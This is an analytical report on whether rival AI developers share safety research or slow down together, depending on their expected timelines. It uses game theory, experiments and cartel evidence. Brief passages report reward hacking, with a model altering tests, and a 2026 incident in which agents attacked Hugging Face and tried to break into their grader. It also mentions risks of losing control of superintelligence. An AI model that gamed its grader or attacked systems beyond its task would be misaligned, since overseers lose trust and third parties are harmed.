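# Expected timelines and cooperation on safety research among AI developers

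## The question: rivals, safety research and the time they think they have

A handful of companies build the world's most capable AI systems. They sell competing products, recruit from the same pool of researchers and try to build more powerful systems first. A serious failure at any of them could harm the public and the rest of the industry, so research that makes AI systems safer is useful to all of them, whoever pays for it.

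When would such rivals share this research, or agree to slow down together? A common answer is that it depends on how much time they think they have. Companies that expect very powerful AI in twenty years have much more reason to keep their word than companies that expect it next year, because they have two decades of dealings ahead of them. An influential source for this reasoning is *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote when all three worked at OpenAI. The answer is plausible, but "more time" can mean several different things, and they do not always affect cooperation in the same direction.

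### Developers and safety research

In this report, a *developer* is a company that builds AI systems at or near the most capable level, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. *Safety research* is work on making AI systems reliable, controllable, testable and secure, rather than more capable.

Some safety research is alignment work, which tries to make a system do what its developers intend. Developers often train a model by having an automatic grader score its answers, and models learn to exploit faults in the grader, which researchers call reward hacking. A coding model might, for instance, alter a test instead of repairing the program. Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he says he expects that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will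 help for the next few generations of models. He also thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence, meaning AI far more able than people, under control.

Model testing measures what a system can do and how it behaves. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, tests public models for abilities that could speed up AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's results for late 2026.

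Incident reports let rival developers look for the same fault in their own systems. In 2026, during an evaluation, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to and tried to break into the grader scoring them. METR investigated and published an account. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that every developer should act as if the incident had happened to it, and acknowledged similar, less severe incidents at Anthropic.

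### A ladder of cooperation

Developers can cooperate on safety in ways that differ a great deal in cost. It helps to arrange them as a ladder:

1. **Publishing results.** A developer releases a safety method or finding for anyone to use. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, makes this part of what he calls a "race to the top", in which other companies adopt published techniques.
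2. **Exchanging incident and threat information.** Developers tell one another, often in confidence, about failures, attacks and attempted misuse.
3. **Testing each other's models.** Each developer gives a rival's staff enough access to search for faults.
4. **Joint research.** Rivals pool people, data or money on a shared problem. Askell and her co-authors suggested common benchmarks, shared datasets for safety research and defences against the misuse of synthetic media.
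5. **Common standards.** Developers settle on the tests a model must pass, or the protections it must have, before they use or release it.
6. **Agreed pacing.** *Pacing* means advancing capabilities no faster than safety research can keep up. A developer can do this alone; on the top rung, rivals do it together.

On higher rungs, a developer generally gives away more and depends more on the others doing the same. A developer can publish without a partner, but one that keeps to an agreed pace while its rivals ignore it falls behind. Higher rungs also raise more antitrust questions. The order is only rough, because a frank incident report may reveal more about how a company trains its models than a joint benchmark would.

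Even the middle rungs, such as outside testing, can expose sensitive information. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR does not build competing models, but a rival doing the testing would see that kind of material directly unless the host withheld it.

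### Two games

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can describe the problem compactly. Its central idea is the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own. An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good for any of the players.

Suppose developers A and B each decide once whether to share or withhold their safety research. The payoffs below are invented, with A's listed first, and higher numbers are better.

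| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A withholds** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B shares, A gets 5 by withholding and only 3 by sharing. If B withholds, A gets 1 by withholding and 0 by sharing. So A withholds in either case. B reasons the same way, and they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each by both sharing. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, and its only Nash equilibrium is for both to withhold.

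Now cut the reward for taking without giving from 5 to 2, perhaps because a small lead is worth little when a rival's unsafe system could damage the whole industry:

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A withholds** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a *stag hunt*, named after the story of hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Sharing is now A's best choice if B shares, and withholding is best if B withholds, so there are two equilibria. A's choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks B is to share. If that probability is *p*, sharing is worth 3*p* on average and withholding is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so sharing is better when *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives 3*p* for sharing and 1 + 4*p* for withholding, so withholding is better whatever the value of *p*.

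In a stag hunt, meetings, inspections and a good record may be enough to secure cooperation, because each side only has to believe that the other will cooperate. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, that belief does not help, so the payoffs have to change.

### Where the simple thesis comes from

Askell and colleagues write the general condition with four payoffs. Let *a* be what a developer gets when both cooperate, *b* when it cooperates alone, *c* when it defects on a cooperating rival and *d* when both defect. Cooperating is rational when

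*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Their five factors that favour cooperation correspond to the terms of this inequality. High trust means a larger *p*, and shared upside a larger *a*. With low exposure, a developer loses less if it alone cooperates, so *b* is not so bad. Low advantage means a smaller *c*, and shared downside a smaller *d*.

Rivals who will meet again have a reason to cooperate early, because cooperation earns trust and may be reciprocated, while betrayal may bring retaliation. For this reason, the authors remark that a repeated prisoner's dilemma may come to resemble a stag hunt. In another note, they add that if AI progress is very rapid, responsible development may be closer to a one-shot game, which weakens the incentive to cooperate. Together, these points support the simple thesis that more time leads to more cooperation. The authors also note that a company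 that expects to deal with customers and regulators for a long time has reasons to invest in safety that don't depend on its rivals.

This is a theoretical argument with explicit assumptions. It assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, and allows that AI development might be a perpetual race. It treats cooperation as all or nothing, though in practice cooperation comes in degrees and a breach may be hard to recognise.

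Their argument has two further limits. First, it supports the middle of the ladder only indirectly. "Cooperating", in their model, means keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safety in the expectation that others will too. Sharing research is a means to that end, because joint work builds trust and shows each side what the other is doing. Second, they link one-shot play to the speed of progress, not its date. A sudden leap in 2045 could leave rivals as little time to respond to one another, once it began, as one in 2027.

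A shorter timeline can also move some factors in favor of cooperation. If disaster looks close, mutual recklessness looks worse, so *d* falls and cooperation should become more attractive. Amodei called for the industry to slow down in September 2026 after concluding that progress had sharply accelerated, the opposite of what one would expect from the simple thesis. But a disaster caused by a reckless rival also harms the developer that behaved well, so *b* may fall along with *d*, and fear of disaster alone does not determine whether cooperation becomes more attractive.

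### Three meanings of "longer timelines"

A *timeline* is a developer's belief about when very powerful AI will arrive. The end point varies. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes, among others, the time until AI takes over AI research, until human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and until AI is visibly in charge. Moving any end point back can mean three things.

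**The final prize is further away.** The *final prize* is the gain from reaching very powerful AI first, as distinct from ordinary profits earned on the way. In the extreme case, called *winner-take-all*, the first to finish gets the whole prize. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described such an ending to employees, in which a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips on which AI runs. People usually value a distant gain less than a near one, so they are less tempted to cheat for a prize that is further away.

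The *horizon* is the length of time over which rival AI developers expect to keep dealing with one another before the race is decided. If it is longer, they expect to meet more times. Every model release, incident or standards meeting in that period is a chance to reward a rival's good conduct or respond to bad conduct.

**Safety research has more time to catch up.** This could reduce the danger even if the developers never shared anything.

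A nearer prize often leaves rivals fewer chances to respond to each other, but not always. Two companies that exchange safety findings every month have 24 such chances if the prize is two years off, while two that deal once a year have only six if it is six years off. The rivals may also change, and a developer that expects to drop out has a short horizon even if the prize is distant. In the scenarios in Forethought's rough research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), one of today's leaders very likely builds transformative AI if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027. If that takes until 2035, other companies or a government project may have overtaken today's leaders.

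Some extra years are worth more to safety research than others. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time were too weak to show the problems that matter. He compares it to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He argues that even an extra year or two with current models could greatly reduce the risk. The forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) disagrees about how much time is needed, arguing in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Forethought expects longer timelines to bring a larger safety field and probably a slower final acceleration. It also raises the possibility that today's systems, which learn from human text, are unusually safe. If advanced AI arrives later, it is more likely to be some other kind of system, and some of the research done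 in the meantime might then not carry over.

Cooperation can also affect timelines because, as Mowshowitz points out, timelines become longer if developers or governments act together to limit the pace of AI development. Finding long timelines and cooperation together would not, by itself, show which had caused the other.

### What people believed in late 2026

Expected timelines have shortened a great deal. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and notes that estimates have fallen quickly since.

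The sharpest recent revision followed METR's assessment of Anthropic in early November 2026. METR estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI's contribution. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. The term refers roughly to the point at which a company would rather keep its automated researchers than the best human team without AI. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timeline in their group, had given even odds that this would happen before 2029. Mowshowitz thought 2027 somewhat less likely than not. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government would exist within a year if there was no slowdown.

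Patel also changed his mind. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) he expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Two weeks later he hosted a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, and Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027.

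The heads of the developers lean towards the shorter timelines, but state them less precisely. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wrote in June that powerful AI was likely if existing trends continued for only another year or two. In a plan from the same month, OpenAI anticipated that AI systems might be doing a considerable part of its research alongside its staff by March 2028, according to 新智元's Chinese-language report *奥特曼押注2028* (2026). Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, reported that Altman said on a podcast released on December 6 that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", the hypothetical point at which AI advances beyond human control and comprehension. Altman gave no date and said that limits on speed would be necessary.

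Such statements are imperfect evidence of what developers believe. OpenAI published its plan on the day it filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, when a bold account of the future could help attract investors. People within the companies also disagree about timelines. Erdil works at one developer, and Christiano sits on the board of another. This disagreement matters for cooperation because a developer that expects to deal with its rivals into the 2040s still has to account for one that expects those dealings to end next year.

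## Repeated dealings: how a longer horizon can sustain cooperation

Rivals who will deal with each other again have a reason to keep sharing their safety research, because withholding it could provoke retaliation. A short calculation shows how long their horizon must be for that threat to outweigh the gain from withholding.

### The grim-trigger condition

The payoffs are the same as in the earlier example, labeled here with game theorists' usual letters. A developer gets *T* = 5 (the temptation) for withholding while the other shares, *R* = 3 (the reward) when both share, *P* = 1 (the punishment) when both withhold, and *S* = 0 (the "sucker's payoff") for sharing alone.

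Suppose both developers follow a rule called *grim trigger*, under which each shares until the other withholds, then withholds for ever. This is the harshest response available within the game, so if it cannot keep both sides sharing in every round, no milder response can.

The *discount factor*, δ, is the weight a developer gives to the next period's payoff relative to this period's, between 0 and 1. A developer that keeps sharing gets *R* now, *R* again next period with weight δ, then with weight δ², and so on, which adds up to *R*/(1 − δ). A developer that cheats gets *T* once and *P* in every later period, which adds up to *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Sharing is at least as good when

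*R*/(1 − δ) ≥ *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ),

and this rearranges to

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With the example's numbers, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. A developer that gives the next period less than half the weight of this one will cheat.

Above the threshold, mutual sharing and mutual withholding are both equilibria. If A expects B to withhold forever, A's best reply is to withhold forever too, no matter how patient A is. A longer horizon therefore makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

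### Trading horizon against detection

The discount factor depends on the interest rate and on how long a period lasts. In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, a study of price-fixing cartels, Levenstein and Suslow (2010) write it as *e* raised to the power −*r*τ, where *r* is the interest rate, τ is the time between periods and *e* is about 2.718.

A race gives developers another reason to discount the future, because it might end before the next period arrives. Suppose the end has a constant *hazard rate*, meaning that the chance per year of its happening now, if it has not happened yet, stays the same. If the expected horizon is *H* years, that rate is 1/*H*. The relevant period is the *detection lag*, *L*, the time between a breach and its discovery, because a cheat goes on collecting *T* until the other side finds out. So

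δ = exp(−(*r* + 1/*H*)*L*).

At an interest rate of 10% (*r* = 0.1), δ is at least 0.5 only if (0.1 + 1/*H*)*L* is no more than about 0.69. If a breach takes a year to discover, the developers must expect their dealings to last at least 1.7 years. If it takes three months, 0.4 years is enough. Faster detection can therefore make up for a shorter horizon, and developers have more control over how closely they watch one another than over when very powerful AI arrives.

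Ordinary impatience matters much less with a two-year horizon, where the interest rate adds only 0.1 to the discount rate and the possible end of the race adds 0.5. But because of the interest rate, no horizon is long enough to sustain cooperation if a breach would take more than about seven years to detect.

The detection lag also varies with the level of cooperation. A developer would quickly notice if its rival stopped publishing safety methods altogether, but it may take much longer to notice that the rival is publishing minor methods and withholding the best ones. A training run that breaks an agreed pace could stay hidden for months, since developers use new models internally before they release them. Two developers that expect to deal with each other for one more year might therefore manage a regular exchange of incident reports but not a joint slowdown.

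This assumes that a breach, once discovered, is unmistakable. Levenstein and Suslow describe how hard it is for cartel members to identify a breach when they see only their own sales. A fall in sales might mean that a partner has secretly cut its price, or only that customers are buying less. Similarly, a developer that receives no incident reports from a rival for six months may not know whether the rival is withholding reports or has had no incidents. Under grim trigger, one false alarm would end cooperation for good, so a workable arrangement needs either better evidence or a more forgiving rule.

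### When neither side is sure of the other

The 0.5 threshold assumes that each developer is confident the other will start by sharing. Because neither expects to share alone, *S* does not appear in the threshold.

Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to follow grim trigger or to withhold from the start. If A shares, it gets a discounted total of 3/(1 − δ) against a grim-trigger rival. Against a rival that always withholds, it gets 0 in the first period and 1 in each later period, because A stops sharing too. If A withholds, it gets 5 in the first period and 1 in each later period against a grim-trigger rival, and 1 in every period against one that always withholds. On average, sharing is better when δ is at least 0.6.

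Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) give the general form of this test, which economists call *risk dominance*, in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*. Cooperation passes when it is the better reply to a partner who is equally likely to cooperate or defect. In the example, this requires a horizon of about 2.4 years with a one-year detection lag, or about six months with a three-month lag.

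The same reasoning gives the minimum confidence a developer must have in its rival for sharing to be the better choice. The figures below use the example's payoffs and a 10% interest rate.

| Expected horizon | Confidence needed, one-year detection lag | Confidence needed, three-month detection lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | sharing never pays | 19% |
| 2 years | 70% | 9% |
| 5 years | 21% | 4% |
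| 10 years | 12% | 3% |

When detection is slow, lengthening the horizon from two years to five makes sharing sensible even for a fairly suspicious developer, rather than only for a trusting one. Going from five years to ten adds much less. The exact figures depend on the invented payoffs, but the pattern does not. Extra time helps cooperation most just above the threshold and adds little far above it.

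### How students respond to a longer future

Economists have tested these thresholds in the laboratory, usually by telling players the chance of another round. That chance serves as the discount factor.

In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) had 390 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, play prisoner's dilemmas anonymously over computers for money. In half of the sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the pairs would play another. Once they had some practice, the students cooperated about 9% of the time in one-shot games, 27% when the chance of another round was one half, and 38% when it was three quarters.

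Dal Bó also used two similar-looking sets of payoffs. By the grim-trigger formula, the chance of another round must be at least 0.54 to sustain cooperation with the first set and 0.45 with the second, so a one-half chance is slightly too low for the first but high enough for the second. Both students in a pair cooperated in about 3% of the rounds with the first set and 19% with the second. Cooperation was more common above the threshold, though most pairs there still failed to cooperate.

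Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, gave players more time to learn. Their 266 students at New York University each played between 23 and 77 repeated games, with a new random partner each time. The temptation was worth 50 points, mutual defection 25 and cooperating alone 12. The experimenters varied the reward for mutual cooperation and the chance of another round. This is how often students cooperated in the first round of a game:

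| Chance of another round | Reward of 32 | Reward of 40 | Reward of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 10% (not an equilibrium) | 19% (an equilibrium, but risky) | 39% (also the safer bet) |
| Three quarters | 26% (an equilibrium, but risky) | 61% (also the safer bet) | 85% (also the safer bet) |

The groups' cooperation rates diverged as players gained experience. Where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, it fell from 29% in the early games to about 6% in the late ones. Where it was an equilibrium but not the safer choice, it fell from 31% to 22%. It rose, from 47% to 71%, only where it was both an equilibrium and the safer choice, and even there it declined in three of the nine sessions.

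The later survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette pools 15 papers with 2,415 participants and finds the same thing. When cooperation was an equilibrium but not the safer choice, people cooperated about as rarely as in one-shot games. So 0.6 is a better guide for developers than 0.5, but it is still a minimum, because cooperation rates were high only when conditions were comfortably better than that.

The survey also shows that the chance of another round affects cooperation more once people have had practice. For one set of payoffs, it estimates the effect of raising that chance from about 10% to about 90%. In people's first repeated game, cooperation rose only from 49% to 62%. By their fifteenth game, it rose from 20% to 81%.

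This is the most serious difficulty in applying the results to AI developers, who will go through this race once. In that respect they are like students in their first game, on whom a longer horizon had a modest effect. Unlike the students, developers can talk, hire people to think the problem through and draw on years of other dealings with the same rivals. But the students had an easier task, since they faced one partner at a time, knew the payoffs and learned after every round exactly what the partner had done. In an experiment by Aoyagi and Fréchette, which Dal Bó and Fréchette cite, players received a noisy signal of what their partner had done, and cooperation fell as the signal got worse.

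The evidence on forgiveness is more encouraging. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated that two rules accounted for about 80% of their experienced students' choices: always defect, and *tit for tat*, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. They found little sign of grim trigger. A developer that responded to a missed report by withholding one of its own, and resumed when its rival did, would be acting more like the cooperative students than one that ended the exchange permanently.

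### Two developers with different timelines

In the experiments, everyone knew the chance of another round and knew that the others knew it. AI developers have no shared estimate of that chance. Suppose developer A shares Ege Erdil's timeline and expects 14 more years of dealings, while developer B shares Daniel Kokotajlo's and expects one more year. If detection takes a year, A's discount factor is 0.84 and B's is 0.33.

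Developer A would keep to an agreement, but A can predict that developer B would not, so A has no reason to start sharing either. Whether the agreement holds therefore depends on the shorter of the two horizons, not on their average.

Cooperation depends on each developer's timeline and on what its rivals believe that timeline to be. If a company tells investors that superintelligence is a year away, its rivals have reason to trust its promises less, even if its staff privately expect a longer wait. The company can't easily reassure them by claiming a longer timeline, because a developer that planned to cheat would make the same claim.

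Either faster detection or better terms for B could sustain cooperation. With a one-year horizon, B will keep its word if A can discover a breach within about seven and a half months, or within about five and a half if B is also unsure of A. As for better terms, the two developers in the example together gain 6 in each period when both share. If B received 3.67 of this instead of 3, it would keep sharing even with a one-year detection lag, and the remaining 2.33 would still be enough for the more patient A. In practice, A might contribute more researchers or computing power to a joint project. A's managers and investors might not accept contributing more to make up for a rival's impatience.

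### What price cartels show

Price-fixing cartels face this problem. Each member can make more money by secretly undercutting the others, and the others cannot sue a member who cheats, because the agreement is illegal.

Levenstein and Suslow studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, and half lasted at least seven. Changes in market interest rates had no apparent effect on a cartel's chance of breaking up in a given year, but cartels with a member close to bankruptcy were more likely to collapse.

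In the theory they draw on, one weak member can undermine cooperation. A firm that expects to leave the market has a short horizon, and its partners cannot punish it after it has gone. Stronger firms may then prefer to drive it out with low prices rather than cooperate with it. An AI developer that is running out of money, or that expects a rival to finish first, would be in a similar position, even if superintelligence were far away.

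The interest-rate result did not hold up in a different sample. Levenstein and Suslow (2015), in *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, examined 247 American cartels prosecuted between 1961 and 2013. Each percentage-point increase in the real interest rate was associated with an 8% higher risk of breakup (95% confidence interval 1% to 15%), while their measures of financial weakness showed no clear effect. They suggest that interest rates varied more over the longer period, which would make an effect easier to detect. They also had to measure financial weakness across whole industries, because most cartel members were private companies that published no accounts.

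Both results fit the idea that impatience breaks up cartels, but they don't settle what causes the impatience. They also cover a much narrower range of discount rates than AI timelines imply. In the formula for the discount factor, adding one percentage point of interest has the same effect as shortening a ten-year horizon to about nine years. Shortening that horizon to two years has the same effect as adding 40 percentage points. Real interest rates in the American data never went above 9.3%, so no cartel in that sample faced anything close to the change in outlook that some AI developers have had.

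The cartels' methods of monitoring their members may be more instructive than their interest rates. About 80% of the international cartels exchanged figures on sales, production or prices so that members could check on one another. Members of a European pipe cartel had their auditors certify annual sales, then swapped the certificates. Other cartels sent their figures to Fides, a Swiss company that combined them and returned the totals. Such arrangements help members detect a breach sooner and tell it more easily from bad luck.

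A third of the cartels also agreed in advance how to compensate a member that sold less than its share. Usually, the firms that had sold too much bought products from those that had sold too little. Cartels with such agreements were less likely to break up. The threat of retaliation was almost universal, but only 19% of the cartels had to retaliate. Those that did were more likely to break up, though Levenstein and Suslow note that punishment often accompanied a dispute about the cartel's terms.

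A safety research agreement among AI developers could settle in advance what happens when one of them falls behind on its contributions, perhaps by having it supply extra testing staff the following quarter. The partners then wouldn't have to end the exchange over every shortfall.

Cartels resemble AI developers more closely than students do. A cartel usually has few members, 7.4 on average in the international sample, and they are large firms run by professional managers with high stakes. But most of those cartels sold intermediate goods such as chemicals, steel and paper, in markets that changed little from year to year. If a member cheated, the others could cut their prices and recover later. A developer that loses a winner-take-all race may have no later chance to respond. Cartel members could also count tonnes and compare prices, but there is no comparable unit for the quality of a safety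 finding.

The samples also contain only cartels that the authorities caught. Very short-lived cartels are more likely to have escaped notice, so the true average life is probably shorter. Nearly four-fifths of the international cartels ended through antitrust action, which makes it harder to tell how long they would have lasted otherwise. Levenstein and Suslow reply that a firm often reports its own cartel once the cartel is no longer profitable, so even those that ended through antitrust action may have ended for economic reasons.

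### A last round that everyone can see

So far, the race has always had some chance of continuing. Suppose instead that two developers know that exactly four rounds remain. In the fourth, neither has anything to lose by withholding, so both withhold. In the third, each knows that the other will withhold next time whatever happens, so cooperating now brings no later benefit and both withhold. By the same reasoning, both withhold in the second round and then in the first. Game theorists call this reasoning *backward induction*.

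Dal Bó compared cooperation in games with a known end and games without one. Some students played games of exactly four rounds. Others played games with a three-quarters chance of another round after each one, which also last four rounds on average. In the first round, 35% cooperated in the fixed-length games and 46% in the others. By the fourth, the rates were 11% and 35%. Both kinds of game had the same expected length at the start, so the gap came from knowing which round would be the last.

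Even so, 35% is well above the zero that backward induction predicts. In *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982), Kreps and colleagues showed how doubt about the other player can explain such cooperation. If A thinks B might be the kind of player who returns cooperation, A has a reason to cooperate for a while. B then has a reason to keep up that impression, even if B is not that kind of player.

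In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) studied how people's behaviour changes as they gain experience with games of a fixed length. They reanalysed five earlier experiments with 340 participants, then ran a new one in which students played 20 or 30 games of four or eight rounds, with payoffs that made cooperation either easier or harder.

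As students played more of the easier eight-round games, first-round cooperation rose to nearly 90%, but cooperation also broke down sooner. In the early games it held up for about six rounds before falling sharply, and in the later games it held up for only four or five. Students were learning to cooperate up to a chosen round and then defect. The best reply to a partner who will defect in round seven is to defect in round six, so students gradually began defecting earlier.

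Embrey and colleagues also asked why longer games produce more cooperation. One possibility is that people find it hard to reason backwards through many rounds. To test this, they compared eight rounds of the harder game with four rounds of the easier one. They chose the payoffs so that players in both games needed the same confidence in their partner for cooperation to be worthwhile. First-round cooperation was about the same in both, mostly between 40% and 60%. The number of rounds mattered because it changed the value of cooperating, and the longer chain of reasoning had no noticeable additional effect.

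The breakdown of cooperation can also stop. In *Resilient Cooperators Stabilize Long-run Cooperation In The Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays. The first defection in each game came earlier and earlier for several days, but a group of persistent cooperators then kept cooperation stable.

No AI developer knows the date on which its race will end, which gives some protection against this unravelling. But cooperation can unravel even without an exact date. Suppose both sides are certain that, from the end of 2028 onwards, the chance of further dealings will be too small to support cooperation. Each will then expect the other to stop cooperating at that point, so the end of 2028 works like a last round. A widely shared forecast that the race will be over by a particular year is therefore worse for cooperation than an uncertain forecast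 with the same average end date.

Cooperation can also break down when only one developer knows that the end is close. A developer whose unreleased models have begun to do most of its AI research may realise this before its rivals do. It can then keep accepting their safety findings and quietly stop sharing its own. Rivals can in principle foresee this, so they have reason to grow more cautious as soon as they suspect that anyone is near the end.

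### Stakes that grow towards the end

The grim-trigger condition also assumes that every round is worth the same. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner, 1986) drops this assumption. In the model, a firm that undercuts its partners when demand is unusually high gains more than it would in a normal year. The punishment comes later, when demand is back to normal, so it costs the firm no more than usual. The cartel therefore has to lower its price during a boom to keep its members from cheating.

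The same thing can happen between developers. Suppose this round is worth *k* times as much as each later one. Cheating now gains 2*k*, while the punishment still reduces the cheater's payoff by 2 in every later period, so the threshold for the discount factor rises from one half to *k*/(*k* + 1). If the current round is four times as valuable as each later one, the threshold is 0.8. With a one-year detection lag, the developers need to expect about eight more years together, compared with 1.7 when all rounds are equal. With a three-month lag, they need about 15 months.

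Rising stakes do not always have this effect. If each round is worth more than the last and the growth is likely to continue, future rounds gain value too, so a developer has more to lose by cheating now. Levenstein and Suslow mention a later model by Haltiwanger and Harrington that reverses the original result in a similar way, by letting strong demand in one period carry over into the next. Cooperation is harder to sustain when developers think they have reached the most valuable round and see little beyond it, as a company would if it expected its next training run to settle the race. A company that expects a decade of growing sales has more reason to keep cooperating.

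Evidence from cartels offers little support for the boom theory. Levenstein and Suslow found no link between the business cycle and the breakup of the 247 American cartels they studied. But the theory's main prediction is about prices within a cartel, which can fall without the cartel dissolving. Economic booms also change a firm's sales only modestly, so the finding is weak evidence about a race in which the last round might be worth many times the first.

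### Holding out for better terms

Before developers can keep an agreement, they have to settle its terms. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that a long future makes an agreement easier to enforce, for the reasons already given, but harder to settle. If the terms will apply for many years, each side has more reason to hold out for good ones.

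Developers negotiating a slower pace of AI development have many terms to disagree about. The leader would want everyone to slow down by the same amount, which would preserve its lead. A company in second place would prefer a cap on the most capable systems, which would let it catch up. Each might prefer either deal to an unrestricted race and still refuse the other's proposal.

A *war of attrition* is a standard model of such a standoff, in which both sides lose from delay until one gives in. Suppose the side that gets its way receives 3.5 a year and the side that gives in receives 2.5, while each gets 1 a year until they agree. Detection is quick enough that either deal would hold once made. In the equilibrium where both are equally stubborn, each gives in at a rate of 1.5(*r* + 1/*H*) per year, so the more they care about the future, the longer they hold out on average.

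With a 10% interest rate, the average wait for one side to give in is just under seven months if the expected horizon is two years, and about 27 months if it is 20 years. If safety research is urgent, those extra months could matter a great deal.

A longer horizon still makes the developers more likely to reach an agreement before the race ends. The chance that they fail to do so falls from about 22% with a two-year horizon to 10% with a 20-year horizon, even though they argue for much longer. In this example, Fearon's problem delays cooperation but does not reverse the advantage of having more time.

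The problem is also much smaller for less demanding forms of cooperation. A developer that publishes a safety method has no terms to negotiate, and developers have less to disagree about when exchanging incident reports than when limiting training. They could also agree to pacing terms that expire after six months. Losing the first negotiation would then matter less, so each side would have less reason to hold out. But they would have to negotiate again twice a year, and the talks could fail each time.

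## The final prize against ordinary profits

Threats of retaliation work only if developers care enough about what they could lose in later rounds. In a race for very powerful AI, the payoff at the end may outweigh everything earned before it. A longer horizon gives rivals more chances to respond to each other, and it also gives them more years of ordinary profits from product sales to weigh against the final prize.

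### A race without a clock

The best-known early model of such a race does not include time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins, so precautions reduce a team's chance of winning. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise causes a disaster.

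Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. When *e* is 1, the race is winner-take-all, and losing is as bad for a team as a disaster. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each team's equilibrium safety level is μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, where *n* is the number of teams. If μ = 1 and the prize is winner-take-all, two teams each take half of the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. A team that cuts its safety a little improves its chance of winning, but the extra danger only matters if it wins. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so each has less reason to be careful.

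Knowing more about capabilities makes this race more dangerous. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster rises to 67% whether each team knows only its own capability or both capabilities are public. When capabilities are public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, so close races are the most dangerous.

The teams in this model choose once, earn nothing before the race ends and never meet again. The model therefore explains why rivals cut corners, but it can't show whether a race ending in 2040 would be safer than one ending in 2027.

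### Adding rounds and revenue

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) makes the length of the race a variable. Two developers need *W* rounds of work to win a final prize, *B*. Each round, they also split a market worth *b* in proportion to their speeds. Safe development costs *c* per round and moves at speed 1. Unsafe development avoids that cost and moves at a higher speed, *s*, so it takes *W*/*s* rounds.

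An unsafe developer runs two risks. In any round, others may find out that it is unsafe, and it then sells nothing in that round. A disaster may also wipe out everything it has gained from the race, which happens with probability *p* if the developer is unsafe throughout.

Each developer's strategy is always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means that the developer plays tit for tat, starting with safe development.

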